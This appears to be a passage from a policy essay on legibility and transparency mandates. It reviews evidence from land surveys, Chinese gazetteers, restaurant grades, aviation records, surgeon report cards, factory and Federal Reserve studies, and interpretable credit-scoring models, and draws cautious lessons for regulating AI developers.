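France's land survey is a counterexample. Napoleon ordered a survey of every plot in 1807 because some landowners were paying 2.4 percent in land tax and others 50 percent. Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, followed the survey through 2,697 cantons, or small districts, over about four decades. As it advanced, land-tax revenue fell, and collectors used coercion as much as before. From 1821 the government let landowners influence the surveying. Cantons surveyed before then, under central control, collected more tax per head in 1881 than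 close neighbours surveyed later. The journal version, *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), links the weak results to unstable politics. Revenue is also only a partial test of the survey, because Napoleon wanted it mainly for fairness.

The clearest causal evidence comes from Liberia. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned property owners different versions of a tax notice. Adding the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the share who paid from 2 percent to more than 8 percent, but only if the notice also described the penalties for not paying. Owners apparently had to believe both that the government could find them and that it would penalize them. The effect was still present in the fourth year.

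### Local knowledge that a stranger could read

A state can get better information without a central database. VoxDev's *Tax capacity* reports that in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, city chiefs collected more tax than state agents because they knew more about potential taxpayers. The chiefs' knowledge is metis in Scott's sense, with the usual drawback that a newcomer can't look it up.

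Local gazetteers helped officials in imperial China govern places they didn't know. To prevent corruption, emperors posted officials outside their home regions, normally for three to five years. The court gave them manuals with standard facts about taxes and households, but they also needed to know which families had influence and whether the district had a history of resisting taxes. Much of that was in the gazetteer, an encyclopedia of a county or prefecture that local scholars compiled and updated. New governors often read it before doing anything else.

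Li, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Local Knowledge and State Development*, counted 7,860 gazetteers from 267 Chinese prefectures, compiled between about 220 and 1842. By their estimates, doubling the number of gazetteers in a prefecture was associated with 35 percent more government schools and 43 percent more courier stations, relative to the average. Prefectures with more gazetteers also built more telegraph stations, post offices and modern schools when the Qing dynasty modernised after 1842. In 1896 the governor of Hunan used gazetteer maps to route a telegraph line around fertile fields and ancestral graves.

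Prosperous, educated prefectures could afford both gazetteers and schools, which might explain the link between gazetteers and state development. Li and colleagues adjust for population density, farming conditions and the number of local scholars, and then compare gazetteers within the same prefecture. Detailed county gazetteers predicted state development better than the more summary prefectural ones, and recent editions predicted it better than old ones. Both differences are hard to explain if gazetteers were merely a sign of wealth. Li and colleagues also use the number of gazetteers in neighbouring prefectures to predict a prefecture's own. Neighbours competed and copied one another, but a gazetteer about the next prefecture should be little help in governing this one. This method assumes that neighbours of well-documented prefectures had no other reason to be well governed.

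The tax result is weaker than the others. Doubling the number of gazetteers raised a prefecture's share of the empire's tax by 29 percent of the average share, but shares add up to 100 percent, so this can't show that total revenue grew. In addition, the figures for 1743 and 1820 are quotas that the central government assigned, and actual collections may have differed.

Li and colleagues divided 10,080 topics in the gazetteers into routine ones, such as households and farmland, and ones peculiar to a place. The peculiar topics predicted state-building about as well as the routine ones. This matters for Scott's argument because it shows that a description can be legible to an outsider without being uniform. Such descriptions are expensive, though. The 1640 gazetteer of Jiangyin county cost nearly ten times a magistrate's annual salary, and some gazetteers ran to thousands of pages. In the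 bank loan example, something like a gazetteer would suit an examiner who supervises one lender better than a legislator who wants to compare all lenders.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

A government can also make businesses legible to their customers. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene that restaurants had to display where diners could see them. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen by about 5 percent, that an A grade now brought in more revenue, and that hospitalizations for food-borne illness had fallen by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard argument for disclosure rules.

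In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the hospitalizations with more data and concluded that the evidence does not support the 20 percent fall attributed to grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began, and in 1998 illness dropped sharply across the region. Suppose hospitalizations fell from 100 to 75 in both Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties but stayed at 100 in the north. Comparing Los Angeles with the north would suggest that the grades prevented a quarter of the cases, while comparing it with the neighbouring counties would suggest that they prevented none.

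In their working paper, Ho and colleagues applied the original test to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading in that period, and found the same apparent effect. They also criticise Jin and Leslie for leaving out the most common food-borne pathogen after salmonella.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but they acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles is pronounced only when compared with central and northern California. It is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Grades in Los Angeles might have improved kitchens in nearby counties, for instance through restaurant chains, which would hide a real effect. The end of a regional outbreak seems a simpler explanation.

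The grades may still have been useful. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospitalizations, so the figures vary a lot, and Ho and colleagues say that their improved designs would miss even a substantial effect. The evidence that diners react to hygiene information is better. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a trial with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, in which posting scores reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second. The grades are rough measurements, however. The Transparency Policy Project mentions research by Ho that found significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

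### Flight recorders and confidential reports

Aviation is the most often cited example of mandatory records saving lives. Airliners must carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound. Under international rules, accident investigations are solely for preventing further accidents and leave questions of blame to others.

A flight recorder's usefulness depends on what it records. Two Boeing 737s crashed in the United States in 1991 and 1994 after suddenly rolling out of control. Their recorders stored only a few measurements, not including the rudder's position. Investigators took more than four years after the second crash to conclude that the rudder had probably moved opposite to the pilots' command. Boeing redesigned the rudder controls, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required airlines to record many more measurements.

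Flight recorders do little to help with near misses that nobody investigates. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their company, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting near misses and other safety incidents. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, provided there was no accident or crime.

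Fatal aviation accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much of this is due to records and reports. Engines, simulators and collision warnings improved over the same years, and there is no comparison group of airlines without recorders. The number of voluntary reports doesn't resolve the question, since a rise may only mean that pilots have become more willing to report. Aviation does have evidence from individual cases, in which an engineer can trace a fault from the recording to the redesigned part. Hygiene grades lack such evidence, because nobody can identify a case of salmonella that a grade prevented.

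### What the successes have in common

In the more convincing cases, someone could use the information to take a specific action. The Crown could replace an intermediary, the Liberian tax office could threaten a penalty, and Boeing could change a part. Keeping the record also mostly left the thing being recorded unchanged. A flight recorder doesn't alter how an aircraft flies, whereas the German foresters and Tanzanian officials rebuilt what they wanted to make visible. And people could revise the record when it proved inadequate, as Chinese scholars did with new editions and the FAA did with its list of measurements.

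It is harder to tell whether cooperation helps. Chilean landowners helped the state gather statistics, and pilots report their own errors because they are protected from punishment. But French landowners also took part in the survey of their land, and the cantons where they had more influence collected less tax in the long run. It probably matters whether the people supplying the information would gain from misreporting it. Landowners can lower their tax by undervaluing their fields, whereas pilots who won't be punished for a near miss have little reason to lie about it.

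### When a good register changes hands

Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had excellent population records. Municipalities kept a card for each resident, which included religion, for ordinary administrative purposes. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers and Dutch officials used these records to identify Jews and find their addresses. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, collects this and other cases in which governments used population data against the people it described. Roughly three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and a quarter in France.

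Besides their registers, these countries differed in the form of the occupation and in the chances of hiding or escaping, so comparing them can't isolate how many deaths the registers made possible. But the registers' accuracy, normally a virtue, clearly made people easier to find.

Leaving out names is only a partial safeguard. Seltzer and Anderson also describe how the US Census Bureau helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942 by giving it counts of how many lived in small areas. Rules on access may not help much either if the government is the danger. Coyle (2022) points out in *Socializing Data* that East Germany formally regulated access to the files of its secret police, the Stasi, but its citizens were still transparent to the state.

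*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* argues that beyond some threshold, more visibility weakens a state because people stop trusting it and cooperating with it. Losing that trust may restrain a government that depends on consent, but an occupying army can do without it. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance blew up part of the Amsterdam registry, but most of the cards survived. Identifying information is far easier to destroy before anyone wants to misuse it, as NASA does when it removes names from pilots' reports.

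## How do people and organizations change when they are made visible?

Few of the people on the Dutch registers had any reason to change what their cards recorded until it was too late. AI developers, by contrast, can read a legibility mandate before it applies and work out what an overseer will look at. Their staff may then change how they work, including in ways that legislators did not intend. Economists have modelled how people respond when someone starts measuring or watching their work, and there is good evidence from hospitals, a factory and a central bank.

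### Scored and unscored work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. The standard economic model gave a worker only one task, so it could not represent the opponents' worry. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several tasks that compete for the same time.

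Suppose a teacher is happy to spend ten hours a week preparing lessons without any bonus. With *s* hours on the skills that the test scores and *u* hours on unscored ones, the pupils' benefit is

benefit = s × u,

so they need some of both. On a fixed salary the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are split and agrees to the school's request for an even division, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. Then the school introduces a bonus for test scores. The teacher now works twelve hours, but any hour spent on unscored skills means a smaller bonus, so all twelve go to scored ones and the benefit is 12 × 0 = 0. Test scores have risen and the teacher is working harder than before. Under these assumptions the best bonus is no bonus, even if the test measures the scored skills perfectly.

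Whether the school should pay the bonus depends largely on how badly the pupils need the unscored work. If the benefit were 3s + 2u, the even split would still give 25, but twelve hours on scored skills would give 36, so the school should pay it. The bonus is also more attractive if the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes the rest easier to teach. In general, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure.

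Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure a delay but not attention to detail, which a builder in a hurry would skimp on. Commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality, and they often put deadlines in their contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design.

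An employer can also reduce the problem by dividing up the work. In the model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to someone else.

### Surgeons and their report cards

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery. New York published them by hospital at first and later by individual surgeon. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Supporters hoped patients would find the best surgeons and the others would have to improve. But surgeons usually know more about a patient than the database records, so they can also improve their rate by turning away people whose extra risk the adjustment misses.

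Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 ordinary patients and 100 whose hidden problems make them much more likely to die. Surgery kills 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, but 20 percent of the second group die without it. If the surgeons operate on everyone, 20 of 1,100 patients die, a rate of 1.8 percent. If they refuse the second group, 10 of 1,000 surgical patients die and the published rate falls to 1 percent. But 20 of the refused patients also die, so total deaths rise from 20 to 30.

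In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this effect in national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They also followed everyone who reached hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Surgeons had little control over who was in that group, because patients in an emergency generally go to the nearest available hospital.

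After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

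The report cards also had benefits. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* points out. Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care. But most of them counted only patients who had the operation, so the apparent improvements could have come from a change in who got surgery rather than in how well surgeons did it. The findings of Dranove and colleagues also have a weakness, because they depend on the assumption that nothing else affected heart patients differently in those two states. And a few years may be too short for better surgeons to attract more patients or for worse ones to learn.

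The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) summarizes two studies and suggests that report cards affect quality and the choice of patients only when they are public. If so, keeping report cards confidential would avoid surgeons selecting patients to improve their scores, but would also lose the improvement in quality.

### Seeing the result and seeing the decision

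New York's report cards showed results (how many patients died). Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) shows that letting an overseer also see the decisions behind the results can make things worse. His model is about experts who want to be seen as able, are unsure of their own ability, and have no long-term contract that ties their pay to results.

Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it fits an engineer who inspects machines. Half the machines have a hidden fault, and half of all engineers are good. A good engineer always recognises a faulty machine but can only guess when a machine is sound. A poor engineer guesses every time. Engineers who report what they honestly think are right in

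½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 5/8

of cases, since good ones are right three-quarters of the time and poor ones half the time.

Suppose the employer finds out only whether each verdict was right. A correct verdict raises the estimated chance that the engineer is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. Engineers therefore want to be right and report what they think. Now suppose the employer sees the verdict as well, and expects it to be honest. The estimated chance that the engineer is good becomes:

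| Verdict | Machine was faulty | Machine was sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

Calling a machine faulty never makes an engineer look worse than calling it sound, and it sometimes makes the engineer look much better. An engineer who privately believes a machine is sound will therefore call it faulty. Once every engineer does this, the verdicts are right only half the time and the employer can't tell which engineers are good.

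This doesn't always happen. When faulty and sound machines are equally common and "faulty" is the more impressive verdict, engineers can remain honest only if

(A on sound machines) ÷ (A on faulty machines) ≥ (false alarms) ÷ (true alarms).

A is how much more often good engineers are right than poor ones. False alarms are the share of sound machines that honest engineers would call faulty, and true alarms are the share of faulty machines they would call faulty. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2/3, so the condition for honesty is not met. If good engineers could recognise 75 percent of sound machines, both sides would equal 1/2 and the condition would just be met. The employer would then gain from seeing the verdicts, because engineers would behave as before and the employer would learn more about them. The risk is therefore greatest when one verdict makes an engineer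 look much more skilled than the other.

Prat also finds that "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure". If the employer seldom learns whether a machine really was faulty, an engineer risks little by giving the verdict that sounds impressive. The more reliably results come to light, the safer it is to reveal decisions. Prat therefore expects governments to keep decisions closed until their consequences are visible. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, withholds information about a public decision until officials have implemented it.

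Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that revealing results can also do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. An engineer who wants to be right as often as possible might pass a machine that is probably sound, even though a missed fault could kill someone and a false alarm would only waste an afternoon.

### A curtain around the production line

Managers at a mobile phone factory in southern China could see across floors as long as several football fields, and workers wore hats coloured by rank. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, placed three Chinese-born students there as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their colleagues soon taught them to work one way when a manager was near and another way when nobody was watching.

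The hidden methods were mostly better. The official way to attach bar-code stickers required picking up and putting down each circuit board several times, and one of the students estimated that the workers' own way was at least four times faster. Some stations officially had one operator but needed two to meet the target, so the extra workers left the line when important visitors came. Workers also hid some things that managers had good reason to want to know. On one line, the worker who updated the hourly production chart seemed to write down 240 units every hour without checking.

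The factory paid workers a flat rate per shift, so they earned nothing extra by being faster. They left the suggestion boxes empty, and told the students that managers didn't understand the work and that explaining a better method took longer than hiding it.

Bernstein then ran an experiment using an idea from one of the workers. He hung curtains around two randomly chosen production lines, each with a day and a night shift, and compared them for five months with 28 line-shifts that stayed in view. Output behind the curtains rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. The gain behind the curtains was 24 units an hour, or about 11 percent, although in some of Bernstein's statistical models it is closer to 15 units.

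People sometimes work harder just because they know someone is studying them, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because the night shift thought the curtains were there for the day shift, and its output rose more than the day shift's. Workers attributed the increase about equally to fixing small problems on the spot, trying out new ideas and avoiding interruptions.

Two production lines in one factory are a small sample. The curtains also hid only the workers' actions, since engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers. Prat's model favours this combination of private actions and visible results. The workers' motive differed somewhat from the one in the model, where people try to look clever, because they mainly wanted to avoid the trouble of justifying themselves.

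### When the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that members would stop airing "half-thought-through" ideas if the public could soon read them.

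*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares, using software, what 19 members said in the four years before and after the change. Afterwards, when discussing policy, members spoke about 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, so the meetings became more like a series of prepared speeches.

Because the economy also changed in those years and staff began lightly editing the transcripts, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans, who had less need to build a reputation. The percentages here are for a newcomer relative to a colleague with twenty more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before the change. In the first part of the meeting, on the state of the economy, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48 percent and they raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that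 they were preparing more thoroughly. Economists call this discipline. In the later discussion of interest rates, they made 34 percent fewer statements, asked 52 percent fewer questions and became less likely to disagree with Greenspan, which looks like conformity.

To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members took up topics that newcomers raised. Newcomers became more influential, especially with Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. But taking up a topic doesn't always lead to a better decision, and they did not test whether the committee set interest rates more wisely. The five-year delay may also have helped, since by then people can usually tell how a decision turned out.

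Some disagreement may have moved outside the meetings. According to figures in Calomiris (2020), the Fed's governors, who work in the same building as the chairman, cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Calomiris thinks members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The timing of the drop fits the publication of the transcripts, but it doesn't prove that publication caused it.

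### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Prat's engineers know what an impressive verdict looks like, and their employer can understand the verdict. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen writes about experts whose reasons the public can't follow at all. He builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued in 2002 that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". In remarks published by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, Nguyen explains that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders will often hide their real reasons or invent others.

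Nguyen thinks the damage can go beyond dishonesty. An experienced nurse might call a doctor because a patient looks wrong, although the pulse and temperature are normal. If the hospital makes her justify each call to people without medical training, she could make up a reason. Or she could start calling only when a reading crosses some limit. Her explanations would then be honest, but she would no longer be using what she has learned from experience. Scott would call this knowledge metis. Nguyen makes a similar argument about groups whose members understand something from shared experience and cannot easily explain it to outsiders.

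Experts can also serve themselves when nobody is watching. Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey in which 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients of a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and others felt that treatment was futile. Doctors could hold on to such reasons partly because they did not have to defend them to patients. The Fed's newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly once the public could check. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a sound judgement from a prejudice when both are hard to express.

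Nguyen agrees that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he sees a conflict between trust and oversight that people can manage but not remove. His argument is also strongest against explanations meant for the general public. Another nurse could probably judge whether the first nurse's calls were sensible, and a hospital could count how often her patients turned out to need a doctor. Neither check requires her to explain her reasons in words anyone can follow.

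### What might carry over to AI laboratories

These studies are about surgeons, factory workers and central bankers, so we can only infer how they apply to AI developers. The multitask model probably carries over most easily, because safety researchers also have limited time. If a mandate scores a laboratory's documentation and its results on a fixed set of tests, managers have a reason to move people away from open-ended searches for unanticipated failures. This would do little harm if the documentation had been badly neglected, or if writing it tended to uncover faults. A laboratory could also limit the harm by giving the scored work to one team and leaving another without targets.

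A developer might select what it reports, as the surgeons selected patients. If it has to publish any dangerous ability it finds in a model, it may prefer not to look very hard. Regulators could do as Dranove and colleagues did and study a group that the company doesn't choose, such as every incident that users report.

Prat's advice is harder to follow because AI regulators want to see a laboratory's decisions before the results are known. Some of the harms they worry about would appear late or be irreversible. In his model, people are most likely to say whatever sounds competent when their decisions are watched before the results are known. A regulator could reduce the problem by delaying publication, as the Fed does, or by having qualified inspectors read internal discussions in confidence.

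The factory experiment is better evidence for giving engineers some privacy from their own managers while they try things out, and it would be a mistake to use it to argue that regulators should leave AI companies alone. The workers behind the curtain were trying to meet their managers' targets, and the managers could count defect-free units. A regulator and an AI company may want the system to do different things, and nobody can measure safety with a similar count. Bernstein's later review, *Making Transparency Transparent* (2017), warns that closer observation may lead the people being observed to hide more. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their messages could discuss their doubts by phone instead.

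*Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) shows in a model that making people's conduct visible reduces free riding, but also makes it harder for whoever sets the rules to learn what people value. If every AI company published a safety plan because it would look bad not to, a regulator could learn little from the plans about which companies would have taken the same precautions unobserved.

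## What is lost when a decision rule must be simple enough to explain?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. This duty is harder to meet with a black-box model, which gives lenders some reason to use a simpler rule. Whether anyone is worse off as a result depends on how much explanation the law requires and how much less accurate the simpler rule is.

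### Reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender must answer a complete application within 30 days, and an applicant it refuses has a right to the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that interprets this duty, says in *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender has to list "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

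The commentary also suggests that the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average applicant's and reporting the largest shortfalls. Someone who got 10 points for income, where the average is 30, and 25 for residence, where the average is 28, would see income listed first. This is easy with a scorecard. In a neural network, the effect of income can depend on everything else in the application, so the lender also needs a method for dividing the score among the factors, and different methods can produce different lists of reasons.

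In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders that use AI not to tick a reason on its sample form unless it was the real one. The agency withdrew that circular and a 2022 circular on complex algorithms in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The commentary still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is vaguer. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and it mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" (quoted in Zhang 2025, *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*). Lawyers have argued since 2016 over whether this amounts to a right to explanation, partly because the second phrase appears only in the preamble. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice settled part of the dispute. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after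 an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

A company can explain a black-box model's decision by running the model again with different inputs. So neither US nor EU law forces a lender to give up such a model, though both make a simple rule more convenient.

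### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a "myth" that a readable model must predict worse, an assumption many engineers make. Her claim concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns make sense to a person, such as income or the number of missed payments. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) summarises her as claiming that neural networks and other complex models often have no significant advantage on such data over much simpler ones, once someone has prepared the variables well. The claim is harder to make for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

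One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts use.

Rudin's explanation for such results is that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Income, savings and rent all reflect how much money a household has to spare, so a model that relies mainly on income can predict about as well as one that relies mainly on savings. If thousands of models do about as well as the best one, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably simple. Her argument is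 a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

If two models each misclassify 100 of 1,000 loan applicants and their mistakes don't overlap, they give different results for 200 people. Switching to a readable model can therefore change who gets a loan even if accuracy stays the same.

Readable models can also reveal dangerous patterns that accuracy figures don't show. In the 1990s researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. In their data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would treat asthma as a sign of safety and recommend sending them home. The researchers noticed the danger because a rule-based model trained on the same data contained the pattern as a readable rule.

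Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model, which draws one curve for each variable and adds up the results. It was about as accurate as the black-box models they tried, and a doctor could find the asthma term and correct it. Correcting it might lower the model's measured accuracy, since the test data contain the same misleading pattern, but it would make the model safer to use.

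Newer comparisons mostly support Rudin. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven additive models and seven standard machine-learning models on twenty tables of data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) used 518 variables to predict who would default on a credit card. Their best black box added up the outputs of many small decision trees. Given a random borrower who repaid and a random one who defaulted, it rated the first as safer 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for a simple weighted sum of the same variables.

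Nobody can follow a sum with 518 weights. When Blattner and colleagues cut the variables to five, the average squared error was 0.110, compared with 0.096 for the full sum and 0.093 for the black box. Most of the loss in accuracy came from leaving out variables, and very little from using a plain formula. How much accuracy is lost under a legibility mandate therefore depends a good deal on what the regulator accepts as readable.

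### When a ban on black boxes makes sense

Blattner and colleagues also ask when a regulator should forbid complex models altogether. In their theory, a lender builds a scoring rule, and a regulator with different interests sets limits on it. The regulator might want smaller gaps between ethnic groups, for example, or more caution about a recession. It can't take in the whole rule, so it relies on an explanation, meaning a summary of how the scores vary with a few variables it chooses.

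The regulator can restrict the lender to a simple rule and set every number in it, or it can allow any rule whose explanation shows the numbers the regulator wants. In the second case, the lender complies on the variables in the explanation and does as it likes with everything else.

Suppose applicants differ only in whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a credit line backed by their house, and a quarter of them fall into each of the four combinations. The credit line is a good sign in normal times but a weaker one in a recession, and the regulator worries about recessions more than the lender does. The table shows the percent chance of repayment that each rule would assign. The simple rule uses only past defaults.

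| Past default | Credit line | Regulator's ideal | Lender A | Lender B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 30 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 55 | 65 | 40 |
| No | No | 60 | 55 | 45 | 70 |
| No | Yes | 80 | 85 | 95 | 70 |
| Average squared distance from the ideal | | 0 | 25 | 225 | 100 |

If the explanation covers past defaults, it shows an average score of 40 for people who have defaulted and 70 for people who haven't. Both lenders' rules and the regulator's ideal have exactly these averages, so neither explanation reveals a problem. Lender A's rule is 5 points from the ideal for each applicant, lender B's is 15 points away, and the simple rule is 10 points away. The regulator should therefore let lender A keep its complex model, but does better to ban lender B's.

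In general, the regulator should allow complex models if

(disagreement that the explanation misses) < (detail of the regulator's ideal that the simple rule misses),

with both sides measured as an average squared error. A ban is right if misaligned interests are large and the explanation doesn't capture them, or if simplicity costs little. Rudin's claim bears directly on the right-hand side. If a readable rule can come very close to what the regulator wants, the right-hand side is almost zero, and allowing a black box gains the regulator almost nothing.

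The result changes if the regulator asks about credit lines instead of past defaults. The regulator's ideal scores average 45 for people without a credit line and 65 for people with one. Lender A's scores average 40 and 70, and lender B's average 30 and 80. When each lender shifts its scores to match the regulator's averages, both arrive exactly at the regulator's ideal, so there is no longer any reason for a ban. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation. It covers the variables on which the regulator and the lender disagree, which may not be the ones that best summarise the model. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a law journal article, also concludes that companies can make meaningful disclosures about algorithms too complex to follow.

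Some conflicts of interest arise only because a model has to be simple. A hospital might buy a risk model from a vendor that cares mainly about younger patients. With enough data on all ages, a flexible model can fit old and young patients equally well, so the hospital and the vendor want the same model. A simple rule has to compromise between the two groups, and the vendor would favour the younger one.

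The theory assumes an unusually well-informed regulator that knows what the data look like and exactly where its interests differ from the lender's. The regulator can also enforce precise numbers, and it checks the model before anyone uses it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) extends the analysis to rules and checks at other stages, from before training to after deployment.

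### A test on credit-card borrowers

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a card in 2012. They trained models on more than 200,000 of these borrowers and tested them on others. In their main test, the lender wants to predict default within two years, and the regulator also wants smaller differences in scores between minority applicants and everyone else. The lender approves anyone with at least an 85 percent estimated chance of repaying. The approval gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates.

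| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Black box, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, lender's preferred weights | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's preferred weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The general explanation covered the five variables that best predict default, such as the share of a person's loans with a late payment. The targeted explanation covered the five that best predict minority status, which had more to do with access to credit, such as the average limit on a person's cards. With either explanation, the black box had a smaller gap than the five-variable models and predicted better.

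The paper's introduction makes simple models look worse than the detailed results do, because it states that simplicity reduces the gap by only 1.0 percentage point. In the detailed results, the gap falls *to* 1.8 or 1.0 points. The simple models therefore removed well over half of the gap, and their main weakness was accuracy.

A five-variable model is also a weak version of a readable model. A commercial credit score, used alone, has the same error (0.1031) as the black box with the targeted explanation, though Blattner and colleagues don't report its approval gap. They got similar results when they allowed the simple models and the explanations ten or twenty variables. They did not test the carefully built readable models that Rudin has in mind, which might have come closer. They also had to use names and addresses to guess which borrowers belonged to a minority, a method that tends to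 misclassify minority borrowers who live in mostly white areas.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model predicted defaults in a recession. The unconstrained black box had an error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's own five-variable model. With either explanation, the black box's error fell to about 0.156. An unsupervised black box can therefore be worse for a regulator than a ban, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers created the recession artificially, by assuming that everyone recently turned down for a card would default in a recession and repay in normal times.

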